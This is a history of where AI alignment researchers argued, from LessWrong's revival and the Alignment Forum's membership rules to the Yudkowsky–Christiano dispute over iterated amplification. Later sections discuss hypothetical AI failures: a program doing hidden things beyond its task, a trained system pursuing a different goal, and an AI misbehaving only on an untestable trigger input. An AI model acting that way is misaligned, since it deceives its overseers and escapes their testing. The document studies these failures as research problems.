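A reader named Elo doubted that one site was necessary, since "Crony Beliefs", an essay on a personal blog, had reached nearly everyone through links. Salamon appears to have replied that good ideas do spread, but that a writer who wants to rely on a post without explaining it needs more than this. The writer needs the reader to have read the post, needs to know that the reader has, and needs this to be true of most of the audience. She guessed that writers therefore need something like p⁴, where p is the probability that a given person has read a given post.

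If p is 90%, p⁴ is about 66%, but if p is 50%, p⁴ is about 6%. A writer who wants to rely on three posts, each with a p of 90%, has about a 28% chance of being able to rely on all of them, assuming the three are independent. The exponent is a guess, and she wished she knew how to model the problem more coherently. Still, the calculation suggests why a modest fall in shared reading could force writers to start explaining everything from the beginning.

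### Why authors stayed on their own blogs

Salamon suspected that most of the benefit of a shared site goes to people other than the author. Suppose 30 people follow the alignment debate and each has an essay to publish. Posting an essay on the shared site takes its author two hours of formatting and answering strangers, but the comments save the author half an hour. Having the essay there also saves each of the other 29 people 15 minutes of searching. The author loses an hour and a half, while the others gain seven and a quarter hours in total.

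If all 30 authors post there, each loses an hour and a half on their own essay and saves seven and a quarter hours on the others, for a net gain of five and three-quarter hours. An author who keeps to a personal blog while everyone else moves gains the full seven and a quarter hours. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay on their blogs and save no time.

Salamon asked people to treat posting on a common site as a civic virtue. Someone who was already recruiting bloggers replied that good writers tend to have little civic virtue. Ryan Carey suggested a pledge under which bloggers would move only if enough others did, and a threshold of 200 names was proposed in a follow-up comment. If a pledge needed the signatures of all 30 people in a group, it would work well, because anyone who refused to sign would get nothing. If it needed only 20, people could still hold back and hope that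 others would sign. One commenter said that people had discussed a list like this before and nothing had come of it.

Carey also thought that posting on LessWrong had disadvantages for authors besides the time it took. The site looked old-fashioned, its posts were less likely to spread than posts on Medium, its commenters were harsher, and researchers in machine learning and policy thought less of a post there. Their low opinion would matter most to an alignment researcher who wanted academics to read the work.

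### Independence, links, culture and ownership

A reader named Alexandros objected that strong writers enjoy their independence, and that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson on its first day by requiring people to host their work on the site if they wanted it discussed there. Someone answered that plenty of strong writers publish on Medium or in newspapers. One participant warned that if writers crossposted their work, search engines would rank LessWrong's copy above the original and might treat a small blog as spam. Readers who expected to find everything on LessWrong would also have less reason to visit the author's own site.

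Alexandros wanted LessWrong to collect links instead, as Hacker News does, and host posts only for people who wanted that. The drawback is that readers can then comment in two places, as they had with Kosoy's post in 2015. A blogger could close comments on the original post, but one blogger who was considering this had loyal readers who disliked LessWrong. Another participant asked what was so bad about divided discussion, since it exposed ideas to more people. That defence seems reasonable for a general essay, but it is weaker in a technical dispute, because a critic who reads only one of the threads may miss the answer to her objection.

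Some readers worried that one site would impose one set of assumptions. In the past, LessWrong users had often told critics to "read the sequences". One commenter said this saved a lot of trouble because most of the objections were uninformed and the essays did answer them. Another said critics who did the reading too often found their objection already raised in the comments and never answered. Both could easily be right. Shared reading saves time when the essays are correct, but it can leave their mistakes unchallenged. A researcher who rejected MIRI's premises would gain little from a site where everyone took them for granted.

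One participant suspected a cultish bias in any plan for the community to focus on reading its own writing. Somebody replied that economists mostly cite each other and that this hasn't ruined economics. In December 2016, the blogger Ben Hoffman pointed out a more practical advantage of separate blogs in *Canons (What are they good for?)*. A central site has to decide whether to expel an unhelpful person, but readers of a network of blogs can just stop reading and linking to that person.

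LessWrong was in a poor position to make such decisions. Alexandros could not tell who owned it or was working on it. Other commenters explained that it belonged to MIRI and that the company Trike Apps had donated the programming. A former moderator described being unable to reverse the votes of one banned user, who kept returning under new names to downvote people. Matthew Graves, who wrote as Vaniver and had been coordinating improvements, said that the people who felt able to design changes were not the ones who felt able to spend money. This was the easiest of the objections to address, and many others agreed when Salamon proposed giving Graves sole authority over the site.

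### Whether the argument fits a few dozen researchers

Salamon was writing about a community of thousands, whereas the dispute between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Dai had perhaps a few dozen serious participants. In a group that small, an author can push p close to 100% by emailing everyone the link, and 30 people can agree on a site far more easily than 200 bloggers can.

But email works only if the sender knows who needs the message. Christiano could not know who still relied on the original version of his March 2016 essay, and Dai seems to have missed what Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital about limited AIs. One site with good notifications might have prevented both problems, so part of Salamon's argument does apply to the smaller group.

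Her hope that other readers would make authors answer criticism applies less well. In 2013, Dai was already waiting for replies from MIRI, and everyone on LessWrong could see that he was. MIRI's staff were short of time, and moving everyone to one site would not have changed that.

One commenter wondered whether the best size for such a group was much smaller than LessWrong. This commenter thought small groups meeting in person had produced most of the new ideas, and LessWrong had mainly helped to spread them. Another wanted a separate place for each subject, including technical AI safety, all on one site so that they were easy to find. Someone replied that there should also be a small core of posts that everyone kept up with.

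A common site might help the people arguing or those who only read, and the evidence for these two benefits differs. Hoffman wanted more discussion in lasting public media so that participants could make stable progress and outsiders could catch up and contribute, especially when the insiders were wrong about something the outsiders knew. Participants can get some of the first benefit from email, but outsiders cannot read their emails.

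Readers also greatly outnumbered writers. One commenter cited a survey of LessWrong's users in which 77% of respondents had never posted a comment. Another participant had a friend who wanted to tell the community about a book. The friend could ask an insider for help, but a stranger would have struggled to work out which blogs and Facebook groups mattered. The case for one site is therefore stronger for readers than for participants, and it remains as strong when only a few dozen people are arguing. But a well-kept archive or a guide like Zhu's could do much to help readers find the whole argument without anyone moving to a new site.

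### The first attempt to return to LessWrong

The blogger Sarah Constantin, who had been encouraging others to come back, published a similar appeal, "A Return to Discussion", on the same day as Salamon. Christiano was already taking part. In late November he linked to two essays on signalling from another of his blogs, which drew 38 and 24 comments on LessWrong. On 29 November he added "Recent AI control posts", which drew 20. He was using LessWrong much as Alexandros had recommended, keeping his own sites and linking to them from there. Dai returned in December with a post on using prediction technology to moderate discussions, which drew 15 comments, according to GreaterWrong.

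Alignment was only a small part of the revival. Most of the November posts were about other subjects, including the American election, charity fundraising and how to write for LessWrong. A technical post by Taylor on HCH received two comments, although she may have published it first on the Agent Foundations Forum.

Raymond Arnold reviewed the effort's first month in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, posted on 19 January 2017. He saw a week or two of heavy activity by former regulars, followed by a decent number of good but less inspiring posts. He liked seeing so many of the community's posts in one place, but found the comments' quality a bit demotivating. He thought conversations on Facebook were easier, partly because a page's owner could delete annoying comments. He considered keeping LessWrong for important ideas and letting people work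 out the details in more casual places, which would have given up a good part of what Salamon wanted.

The traffic figures fit his impression. Rice's *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017) shows visits rising from late November 2016, but the rise was small compared with the decline that had begun in early 2012. The data end on 3 January, so they can't show whether the rise lasted.

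Writers who replied to Arnold gave reasons for not posting on LessWrong that had to do with its reputation among outsiders, and little to do with finding an audience inside the community. One called the site a ghetto and said it lacked the respectability for him to share its articles with many outsiders. Another said this was a major part of their own reluctance to post. Meanwhile, the administrators had switched off downvotes to stop the banned user from abusing them, and Graves thought there was a case that this had made the effort lose its momentum.

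Graves also announced that the site would get its own organisation and new software. The old code was an early copy of Reddit's, and volunteers had found it very hard to work with. He gave an optimistic estimate of about two weeks until the replacement was ready for the old database, and perhaps another week to move the data.

### The rebuilt site

Building the new LessWrong took eight months. Oliver Habryka led the programming and ran the project with Ben Pace, while Graves gave part-time support and oversight from MIRI, according to a welcome page on LessWrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had left Arbital earlier that year, gave $10,000 and helped design the software. Habryka had put off starting for some months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the same problems. He published the plan on 15 September 2017, according to GreaterWrong,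 and the open beta began on 20 September.

Habryka agreed with Salamon about the need for shared reading, but put more weight on keeping a lasting record. Physicists publish new results in journals, and the best eventually reach the next generation's textbooks. In his view, the LessWrong community had something like a single textbook, about ten years old, and held its newer discussions on Facebook, where people forgot them within a week. He wanted good posts to enter a permanent collection and good criticism to change what was in it.

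The design gave writers some of their independence back. A new post appeared first on the author's own page, which worked like a personal blog, and on the front pages of the author's subscribers. Moderators or users with enough karma could then promote it to the main front page. Editors would also pick about three posts a week that they wanted the whole community to know.

Votes from established users counted for more. At first, the weight of a vote was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 25 points had a vote worth 2 and a user with 3,125 points had one worth 5. Habryka wanted people with a record of insight to have more influence. But karma also reflects how well a person's views suit existing users, so the rule did little to reassure readers who feared that a central site would enforce one culture.

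Habryka planned to let users with at least 1,000 karma vote on whether to adopt the new site, and expected to archive LessWrong if they voted against it. LessWrong survived, and the team later used the new site's code for a separate research forum on alignment. *Data analysis of LW* (2019), written by a member of the team, reports that by May 2019 the number of people posting each month was back to about three-quarters of its historical level. Votes and views had also recovered, and a typical post was twice as long as before.

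The number of comments was still well below its old level. In the discussion under *History of LessWrong* (2018), a set of activity graphs, one of the site's developers agreed that the relaunch had done relatively little to increase it. A long-time reader in the same discussion found it strange that posts on AI alignment were getting so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, since many more people must now be interested in alignment.

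## The Alignment Forum and its rules for taking part, 2018 to 2026

After rebuilding LessWrong, the same team spent several months in 2018 discussing a replacement for the researchers' own forum, the Agent Foundations Forum, with the people who ran it. The question was whether the new LessWrong software could support one. Raymond Arnold announced a beta version of the Alignment Forum on LessWrong on 10 July 2018, and the forum officially launched on 29 October, according to the EA Forum.

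Besides newcomers' trouble joining the old site, Arnold mentioned that it was difficult to maintain. It also served only one approach to alignment, and he thought researchers with other approaches needed to be in touch with each other. The team gave another reason in the FAQ it published on the AI Alignment Forum at launch. Alignment research was appearing on the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), on Christiano's blog, on the Agent Foundations Forum and on LessWrong. None of these was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people in the field, and where discussions did happen, writers couldn't tell what they could assume everyone knew. Salamon had made much the same argument about LessWrong's whole readership.

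The builders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

### Two sites that share their posts

Established researchers wanted to talk to people who already knew the background, and newcomers needed a place to learn and show what they could do. The team tried to serve both groups with two sites that shared accounts and posts.

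When a member publishes something on the Alignment Forum, the software also publishes it on LessWrong, but most of what is on LessWrong does not appear on the Alignment Forum. Only members can comment on the Alignment Forum, and their comments appear on LessWrong too. Anyone with an account can comment on LessWrong, but those comments stay off the Alignment Forum unless someone promotes them. During the beta, only administrators could promote comments. By the launch, any member could promote a post or a comment, and its author could then answer members' comments on it without becoming a member.

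The two sites keep separate karma. LessWrong shows a main score that combines karma from both sites, with the Alignment Forum score beside it, so its readers can see when a comment is popular with general readers but not with researchers. The Alignment Forum shows only its own score. The software also uses karma to find new members. Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the launch announcement on MIRI's blog, that it would recommend people to the moderators if members often promoted their work and gave them a lot of karma.

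Suppose the graduate student who found a problem in Fallenstein's post in 2015 had found it in November 2018 instead. She opens a LessWrong account and writes her objection under LessWrong's copy of the post, or publishes it as a separate post if it takes three pages. Either way, everyone can read it and Fallenstein can answer it immediately. The exchange no longer needs the four Likes it needed in 2015, and a member who thinks she is wrong can say so in public without first endorsing her objection.

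She is worse off in one respect, because a member who reads only the Alignment Forum won't see her submission until another member promotes it. On the old forum, members could see it straight away on the site they already used. One reader of the beta announcement asked whether a reply on LessWrong would reach the author's inbox or whether authors would mostly ignore such replies. Someone predicted that most authors would check LessWrong's comments too, though perhaps with less interest. Members had already told the team that they wanted those comments to be easier to find.

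### What the first members wanted

The team sent a survey to everyone it invited to the beta, and 34 people replied. They rated eight kinds of content by how often they wanted to see each if the forum had one post a day. A 5 meant a third of all posts, a 4 once every week or two, a 3 every month or two, a 2 every three or four months, and a 1 once a year.

| Type of content | Mean rating |
|---|---|
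| New theoretical alignment research, as at MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research on alignment, as at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and reasons for pursuing each approach | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal or nearly formal work with a doubtful or indirect link to alignment | 3.5 |
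| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of when and how general AI will arrive | 2.2 |

Despite the narrow topic rules of 2015, the invitees wanted machine learning research on alignment almost as much as theory. They also highly rated informal argument about why people chose different approaches, which was the subject of Taylor's post on messy AI. The team chose the invitees, so a wider group might have answered differently.

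Survey respondents also rated whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it didn't matter. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3. Some respondents therefore expected the connection to make them contribute more, and almost none expected it to make them contribute less.

The respondents also predicted that together they would write 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, and the team jokingly promised to report on everyone's accuracy in a year. By August 2021, about 1,020 days after the launch, those rates would have produced roughly 1,000 posts and 3,300 comments. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), published that month, gives totals of about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers.

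New posts probably came in at close to the predicted rate, not twice that rate. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a statistical study of the field's writing, collected 2,138 posts from the forum, including older ones that the team had imported, so the total of 2,000 posts from about a year earlier very likely included imported posts too. The study describes output growing from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400, or slightly over one a day. But the 34 respondents were predicting only their own contributions, and hundreds of other people also wrote for the forum. Most of the 34 probably wrote less than they expected, although a few authors produced most of the posts and some of them may have answered the survey. Comments exceeded the prediction by much more, at about 4.5 per post instead of 3.2. Some of those must also have been imported, and members promoted others from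 LessWrong.

During the beta, participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them all at once. The organisers hadn't expected so many posts, because a similar exercise the year before had produced about two. Several readers complained that they couldn't take them all in, and one pointed out that each author would have got more discussion if the posts had been spread out.

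### Introductions for newcomers and an archive of the old forum

The forum launched with three introductory sequences, or series of posts meant to be read in order. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they try to reason about. Rohin Shah wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, and Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* covered his own proposal. The team planned to release about one post a day for six to eight weeks, beginning with *Embedded Agency* on launch day. Newcomers could find introductions to both MIRI's and Christiano's research on the same site and ask questions below the posts.

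The team also imported the contents of the Agent Foundations Forum and set up redirects from the old addresses to the new copies. Habryka explained that the team planned to close the old site within weeks and had emailed its contributors about the move. The import added Taylor's post, with the long argument between Dai and Christiano beneath it, to the new forum's archive. The team imported only this forum, so Arbital's pages and the discussions on Christiano's Medium blog stayed where they were.

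Some mathematicians found the new site less convenient at first. On the old forum, they could write a post in their own editor and paste it in with its formulas almost intact. During the beta, one author who used many formulas reported that copying a formula in the new editor permanently linked the two copies, so editing one silently changed the other. The author wrote that this "made me doubt my sanity". Habryka's team soon added a plain-text editor that accepted formulas.

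The sequences seem to have helped, but the evidence for how much comes from people close to the project. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both sites, estimated in a December 2025 fundraising post (archived on GreaterWrong) that in 2017 learning enough from public material to contribute to the field was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours. By 2020, it said, many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours using the best of LessWrong. The post also quotes a 2020 remark by Shah, who had written one of the sequences, that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

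The list of introductions also became outdated. By 2021 the team had added a fourth, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. A reader who became interested in alignment late that year started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, found it confusing, and for a while did not know there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and that Christiano's work had moved well beyond iterated amplification. The team agreed to update the list, but in November 2026 the forum's About page still recommended the same four.

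### Visible ranks and the case for a partly closed forum

Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement from the start. The site marked members' posts and votes with a Greek omega. One user complained in the beta thread of "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide ordinary users' "lack of worth" from them. Another liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist topics but wanted an option to hide the alignment posts. A third hoped that everyone could eventually define their own karma scores and choose whose writing to see, so that the Alignment Forum would be one filter among many.

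An administrator gave the fullest defence of the restrictions in 2021, in the comments under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. When the team was planning the site, the researchers it consulted almost unanimously said they would not take part in an open forum, because nearly all open forums had low standards. They were attracted mostly by knowing that almost everything on the site would be worth reading, which also made them more comfortable sending links to colleagues. The administrator thought the public could still take part more easily than in most academic discussion, since anyone could comment on LessWrong.

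The administrator also argued that the Alignment Forum would have failed without its connection to LessWrong, because people will not regularly check many websites and earlier alignment forums had usually failed to keep enough participants. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. The argument is plausible given how Arbital ended, although the invitees' answers suggest that the connection mattered to fewer than half of them.

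### The membership complaint of 2021

The administrator was replying to a PhD student who studied interpretability. The student had applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more before April 2021, and had never received an answer. Meanwhile, he and Owen Shen, a member, wrote a long review of interpretability research with summaries of 70 papers. A moderator suggested posting it on LessWrong and having it promoted, but they used Shen's account to publish it directly on the Alignment Forum. The student was listed as a co-author but could not reply to comments on it. He learned only in April that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them.

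He thought other AI researchers would take the field less seriously if they heard that its forum was closed to them. He also found it strange to have to go through LessWrong, which he considered a site about rationality. He said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his post onto the forum.

The administrator apologised and said that the student's inability to reply was a bug. The application form was also misleading, because the team never answered applications and only looked at them when it next chose whom to invite. Any member could promote other people's work, so a member was more like a journal's editor than one of its authors, and most people with posts on the forum were not members. The team had discussed the student and decided that he didn't yet meet its standard. But the administrator admitted to a possible "blindspot" about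 interpretability, much of which appeared in ordinary computer science journals that the moderators did not follow closely. The administrator also thought the decision might look silly later.

This was a milder form of a problem with the 2015 rules. The people judging newcomers knew their own kind of research best, so a newcomer from another part of the field depended on one of them recognising good work outside it. The administrator also confirmed that a few users did almost all the promoting. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and another person had used the forum for some time without knowing that members promoted comments from LessWrong.

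The site showed a comment box to visitors who had not logged in, which confused people. When they tried to submit a comment, they had to log in, and if they weren't members, the box then disappeared along with what they had written. Several participants wanted the site to show the rules when someone tried to comment, since few people would look for them in an FAQ.

Shah thought the two sides were comparing the forum to different things. The forum was more open than the conversations researchers have at a conference, which are usually private. But academics would compare it to the conference itself, where anyone can submit a paper, and by that standard its stated policies were much more closed. In practice, he added, outsiders also struggle to get papers into conferences because they don't know the field's unwritten rules.

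One of the system's designers concluded that it was clearly not working. The plan had been to keep the standard for membership high, accept that this would make it opaque, and have membership matter as little as possible. The designer still worried that an open forum would attract many more poor posts and comments, and thought the rules would be much easier to relax later than to tighten again. But the discussion persuaded the designer that outsiders needed a more direct way to take part.

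### The review queue

The obvious remedy was a queue, in which outsiders submit work and moderators accept or reject it. The administrator initially opposed this because authors might spend dozens of hours on a post only to have it rejected, and explaining every decision would require two or three full-time staff. The student answered that one sentence of explanation would be enough, as long as authors knew not to expect more. Before the discussion ended, the administrator had outlined a queue that the team could probably manage.

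In August 2021, the team began letting non-members submit posts and comments on the Alignment Forum itself. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission. Whatever they decide, the submission appears on LessWrong immediately, so the author can get replies and make corrections while waiting. The administrators can also see whether members are already discussing it there. Ruben Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success* tells authors that they can check on pending submissions from their profile pages.

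For the graduate student with an objection, the three sets of rules compare as follows.

| | Agent Foundations Forum, 2015 | Alignment Forum, 2018 | Alignment Forum, from August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she can publish a long objection | On another site, with a link from the forum | On LessWrong | On LessWrong, or through the forum's queue |
| When the public can read it | After two members Like it | At once | At once |
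| When a member can reply | After one member Likes it | At once, on LessWrong | At once, on LessWrong |
| When it appears on the forum for members | At once | When a member promotes it | When a member promotes it or an administrator accepts it |
| What she hears if nobody approves it | Nothing | Nothing from the forum, but perhaps replies on LessWrong | At least a sentence, if she used the queue |

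The queue addressed one of the PhD student's main complaints by making the process less passive, but it did not make membership easier to get. In 2021 the forum still had about 50 to 100 members, the same range as at its launch. Its team warned people who worked on alignment professionally that they might not qualify even if their work was excellent. The team would probably offer them membership only after several existing members were excited about having them join. An independent board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions.

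### Rules and activity in 2025 and 2026

The stated rules have hardly changed since. In August 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still showed non-members a notice with the three-day promise and the one-sentence explanation. In November the About page was still the 2021 FAQ, so its figure of 50 to 100 members may be years out of date.

Outsiders' work first appears on LessWrong, which has become much busier. In the December 2025 post on GreaterWrong, Lightcone reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users that year as in previous years. It also reported that new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Lightcone redesigned its moderation tools and cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40%. If the volume triples and each item takes 40% less time, the moderators still have 1.8 times as much work. A good objection from an unknown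 student is also easier to overlook among three times as many posts, even though everyone can read it immediately.

Both sites also depend on Lightcone, which needed about $2 million to continue its work through 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, though it promised to find LessWrong's content a good home. Eli Rose, who used to evaluate Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of safety research agendas. If Rose is right, a shutdown would have left researchers on these sites with no obvious place to go for that discussion.

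In 2026, a group of researchers announced on the forum that they were starting the Alignment Journal, with the kind of formal peer review that the forum's builders had chosen not to adopt in 2018. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the journal's founders acknowledge that research spreads very quickly on forums and that a few papers receive close scrutiny. But they call the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that all but the most popular work often gets no thorough expert review.

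Vanessa Kosoy is one of the journal's eight senior editors, and Christiano is one of its seven advisers. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors want theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and they intend to reject without review any position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They might well have welcomed MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. Dai and Christiano's argument about whether aligned AIs could compete would probably still have needed a forum, because it changed with almost every reply.

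## Whether disputes were settled faster after 2018

By the end of 2018, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai could all argue and read each other's replies on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. If scattering was the main cause of delay, signs of it such as late replies and unanswered objections should then have become rarer. This test is rough because much of the later argument still began in drafts, interviews and private chats, and AI changed enormously over the same years.

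### Yudkowsky's challenge to iterated amplification

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) explained why he thought iterated amplification could not produce a powerful aligned AI. He wrote the text on 16 March and posted it on LessWrong on 19 May, after the site's relaunch but about five months before the Alignment Forum launched. MIRI (2018) also published it on its blog on 19 May. Christiano's replies appeared in the post, below the passages they answered.

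Yudkowsky's main objection was that a team of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass messages around, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even if the person inside did not, but that person would have no influence over what the room ordered in a restaurant. Similarly, he argued, good people who carry out steps they don't understand can't make sure the result is good.

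Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a system could not do. Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose it because no obvious everyday metaphor would let someone use it without really understanding calculus. The workers might manage it by blindly running a program that was itself a general AI, but then nothing would keep that program aligned.

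Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular pressures in how a system is optimised. He wanted to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat the process. He offered to test this on simple tasks, but said he didn't understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider hard.

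Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew different lessons from AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano used as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches for better moves than its network would choose unaided, trains the network to predict what the search finds, and searches again with the improved network. Yudkowsky thought this worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a team of imitated humans would have only its own opinion to go by. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

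Yudkowsky was most enthusiastic about imitating people exactly, because this would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. However, Yudkowsky thought only a superintelligence could make one, and an imitation that merely fooled human judges could contain anything they couldn't detect.

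Christiano said he was not relying on exact imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to a weaker agent's reasoning could spot harmful side effects, and that researchers could learn to identify when an agent was most likely to fail. If Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Christiano had thus told Yudkowsky what would change his mind, which made the dispute easier to resolve.

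Another part of the challenge was out of date. Yudkowsky criticised a plan to train a million predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one would be honest, and then weed out the others by checking them against real people. He estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of thinking. Christiano replied that far fewer samples would probably do. He also said he had mentioned the plan in conversation as one of three possibilities and had since become quite pessimistic about it. He referred Yudkowsky to an essay with his newer ideas. Yudkowsky either had not read it or had not realised that those ideas replaced the old plan.

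Christiano was stricter than Yudkowsky about how slow a method could be. Yudkowsky could have accepted one that ran about 20 times slower than a rival project's AI, but not a million times slower. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal. Yudkowsky had also worried that they might seem to disagree about politics, since a scheme involving millions of people would need trustworthy governments. Christiano answered that their disagreement was almost entirely technical.

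Christiano replied to this long and difficult document within 64 days, while Muehlhauser had taken more than fifteen months to answer Dai's 2012 post. But Christiano had evidently replied to a draft, so little of the speed was due to LessWrong. He called the objections legitimate difficulties and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them, but not Yudkowsky's account of what he currently believed. He still did not see why Yudkowsky thought overcoming them was about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. Yudkowsky still thought the approach would not work, but recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

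### What readers added in the comments

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* drew 54 comments on LessWrong. One participant thought the more important disagreement was about how far the machine learning methods of 2018 could be made safe. To show Yudkowsky's view, the participant quoted his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet having descendants is not their explicit goal. He expected the same of AI, so that a system trained very hard to do one thing would end up with a different goal.

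Christiano answered that evolution had involved no effort to avoid this outcome, whereas developers could deliberately train an AI on situations where the right goal and a wrong one led to different behaviour. They could also supervise each system with one almost as intelligent. He compared the task to breeding an animal for docility, and thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans with fairly basic methods. He had argued with MIRI about some of this before and found its side "really unconvincing". In another thread, a commenter guessed Yudkowsky would respond that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would certainly help in building one with an IQ of 200, but that even the first, very dumb aligned AI would have to come from a learning process powerful enough to be dangerous.

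Another reader made more progress with Christiano, narrowing a general doubt about breaking up problems to a question about how long each worker needs. The reader first doubted that anyone could divide up a problem that would take an excellent scientist a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year. The reader thought they plausibly could, but doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years in total, could match one who had a week. A week seemed long enough to learn what earlier scientists had discovered and build on it, but half an hour did not.

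A more hostile reader wrote that Christiano could not be trusted to avoid destroying the world, because he claimed to have removed all pressure towards misalignment. The reader was relying on a summary from Shah's newsletter, which someone had copied into the thread. Christiano asked where he had made such a strong claim, and quoted the passage in the post that described removing this pressure as his goal. Anyone could scroll up to check who was right, and fewer readers would have noticed the mistake if the post, the summary and the accusation had been on three sites.

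Six weeks after the challenge appeared, Zhu published his FAQ, and Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again in its comments. Yudkowsky supposed that in a world where Christiano's complicated scheme worked quickly, generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks trained against each other) would have worked the first time anyone tried them. Christiano replied that they pretty much had, on the night their inventor thought of them. He didn't think this mattered much to his wider position, since researchers could test alignment methods many times on weak systems.

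Christiano then put numbers on part of the dispute. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods that worked would keep working as AI became more powerful, without much new effort each time. He believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that they would not. Christiano added that even if he lost this argument completely, he would still be far from MIRI's position.

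In early 2018, Christiano was already paying for objections to his approach through *Prize for probable problems*, a contest he ran on LessWrong. Dai won $5,000, mainly for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Another commenter won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, which means combining agents into a system that is harder to attack than any one of them. A year earlier, Dai had complained that hardly anyone was criticising Christiano's work in public. The prize must have helped with that, and Christiano could have offered it on any site.

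### What Christiano thought was still unresolved in 2019

Christiano discussed his disagreement with MIRI in an interview with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, on 13 August 2019. When asked why MIRI thought it would be so hard to align AI built with current methods, he said that he and MIRI had not "gotten a huge amount of traction" in their debates about it. The interview's summary called many of their disagreements "messy".

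By then they had cleared up one dispute, which was partly about words. After what Christiano called a "long obnoxious back and forth", he had started saying "intent alignment" when there was a risk of confusion, to mean that an AI is trying to do what people want. MIRI used "aligned AI" for one that produces good outcomes when people run it. Christiano thought that if an aligned AI later built a second AI that turned against everyone, that was a problem for the first AI to solve, since it would be much smarter than its makers and know more about the situation. MIRI was more inclined to treat it as part of the original problem.

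Christiano also thought MIRI had given "a lot of ground in the last four years" on outer alignment, the problem of choosing a measure of success that reflects what people want. The two sides remained further apart on inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system will pursue that measure. This is Christiano's account, and MIRI might have described its position differently. The four years ran from 2015 to 2019, so they began when the debate was most scattered.

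They disagreed about adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it not to. Christiano accepted that this method has a serious gap. An AI might behave well unless someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, but if its developers can't find them, they can't test it on that input. Christiano thought researchers might close the gap by checking how the AI would respond to a description of the input, or by looking inside the AI to see what its behaviour depends on. He said that MIRI considered both hopeless because they did not get at "the real essence of the problem", and he wanted to know how MIRI had identified that essence.

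He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would work out a complete solution on paper in advance, and believed MIRI put the chance close to zero. He had given a similar figure for a related claim in 2018, so another year of argument had apparently not changed his estimate much. He also thought MIRI had not engaged with even the clearest statement of his hopes from two years before. He partly blamed himself for not explaining them better, and acknowledged that MIRI had no duty to keep up with a proposal that kept changing.

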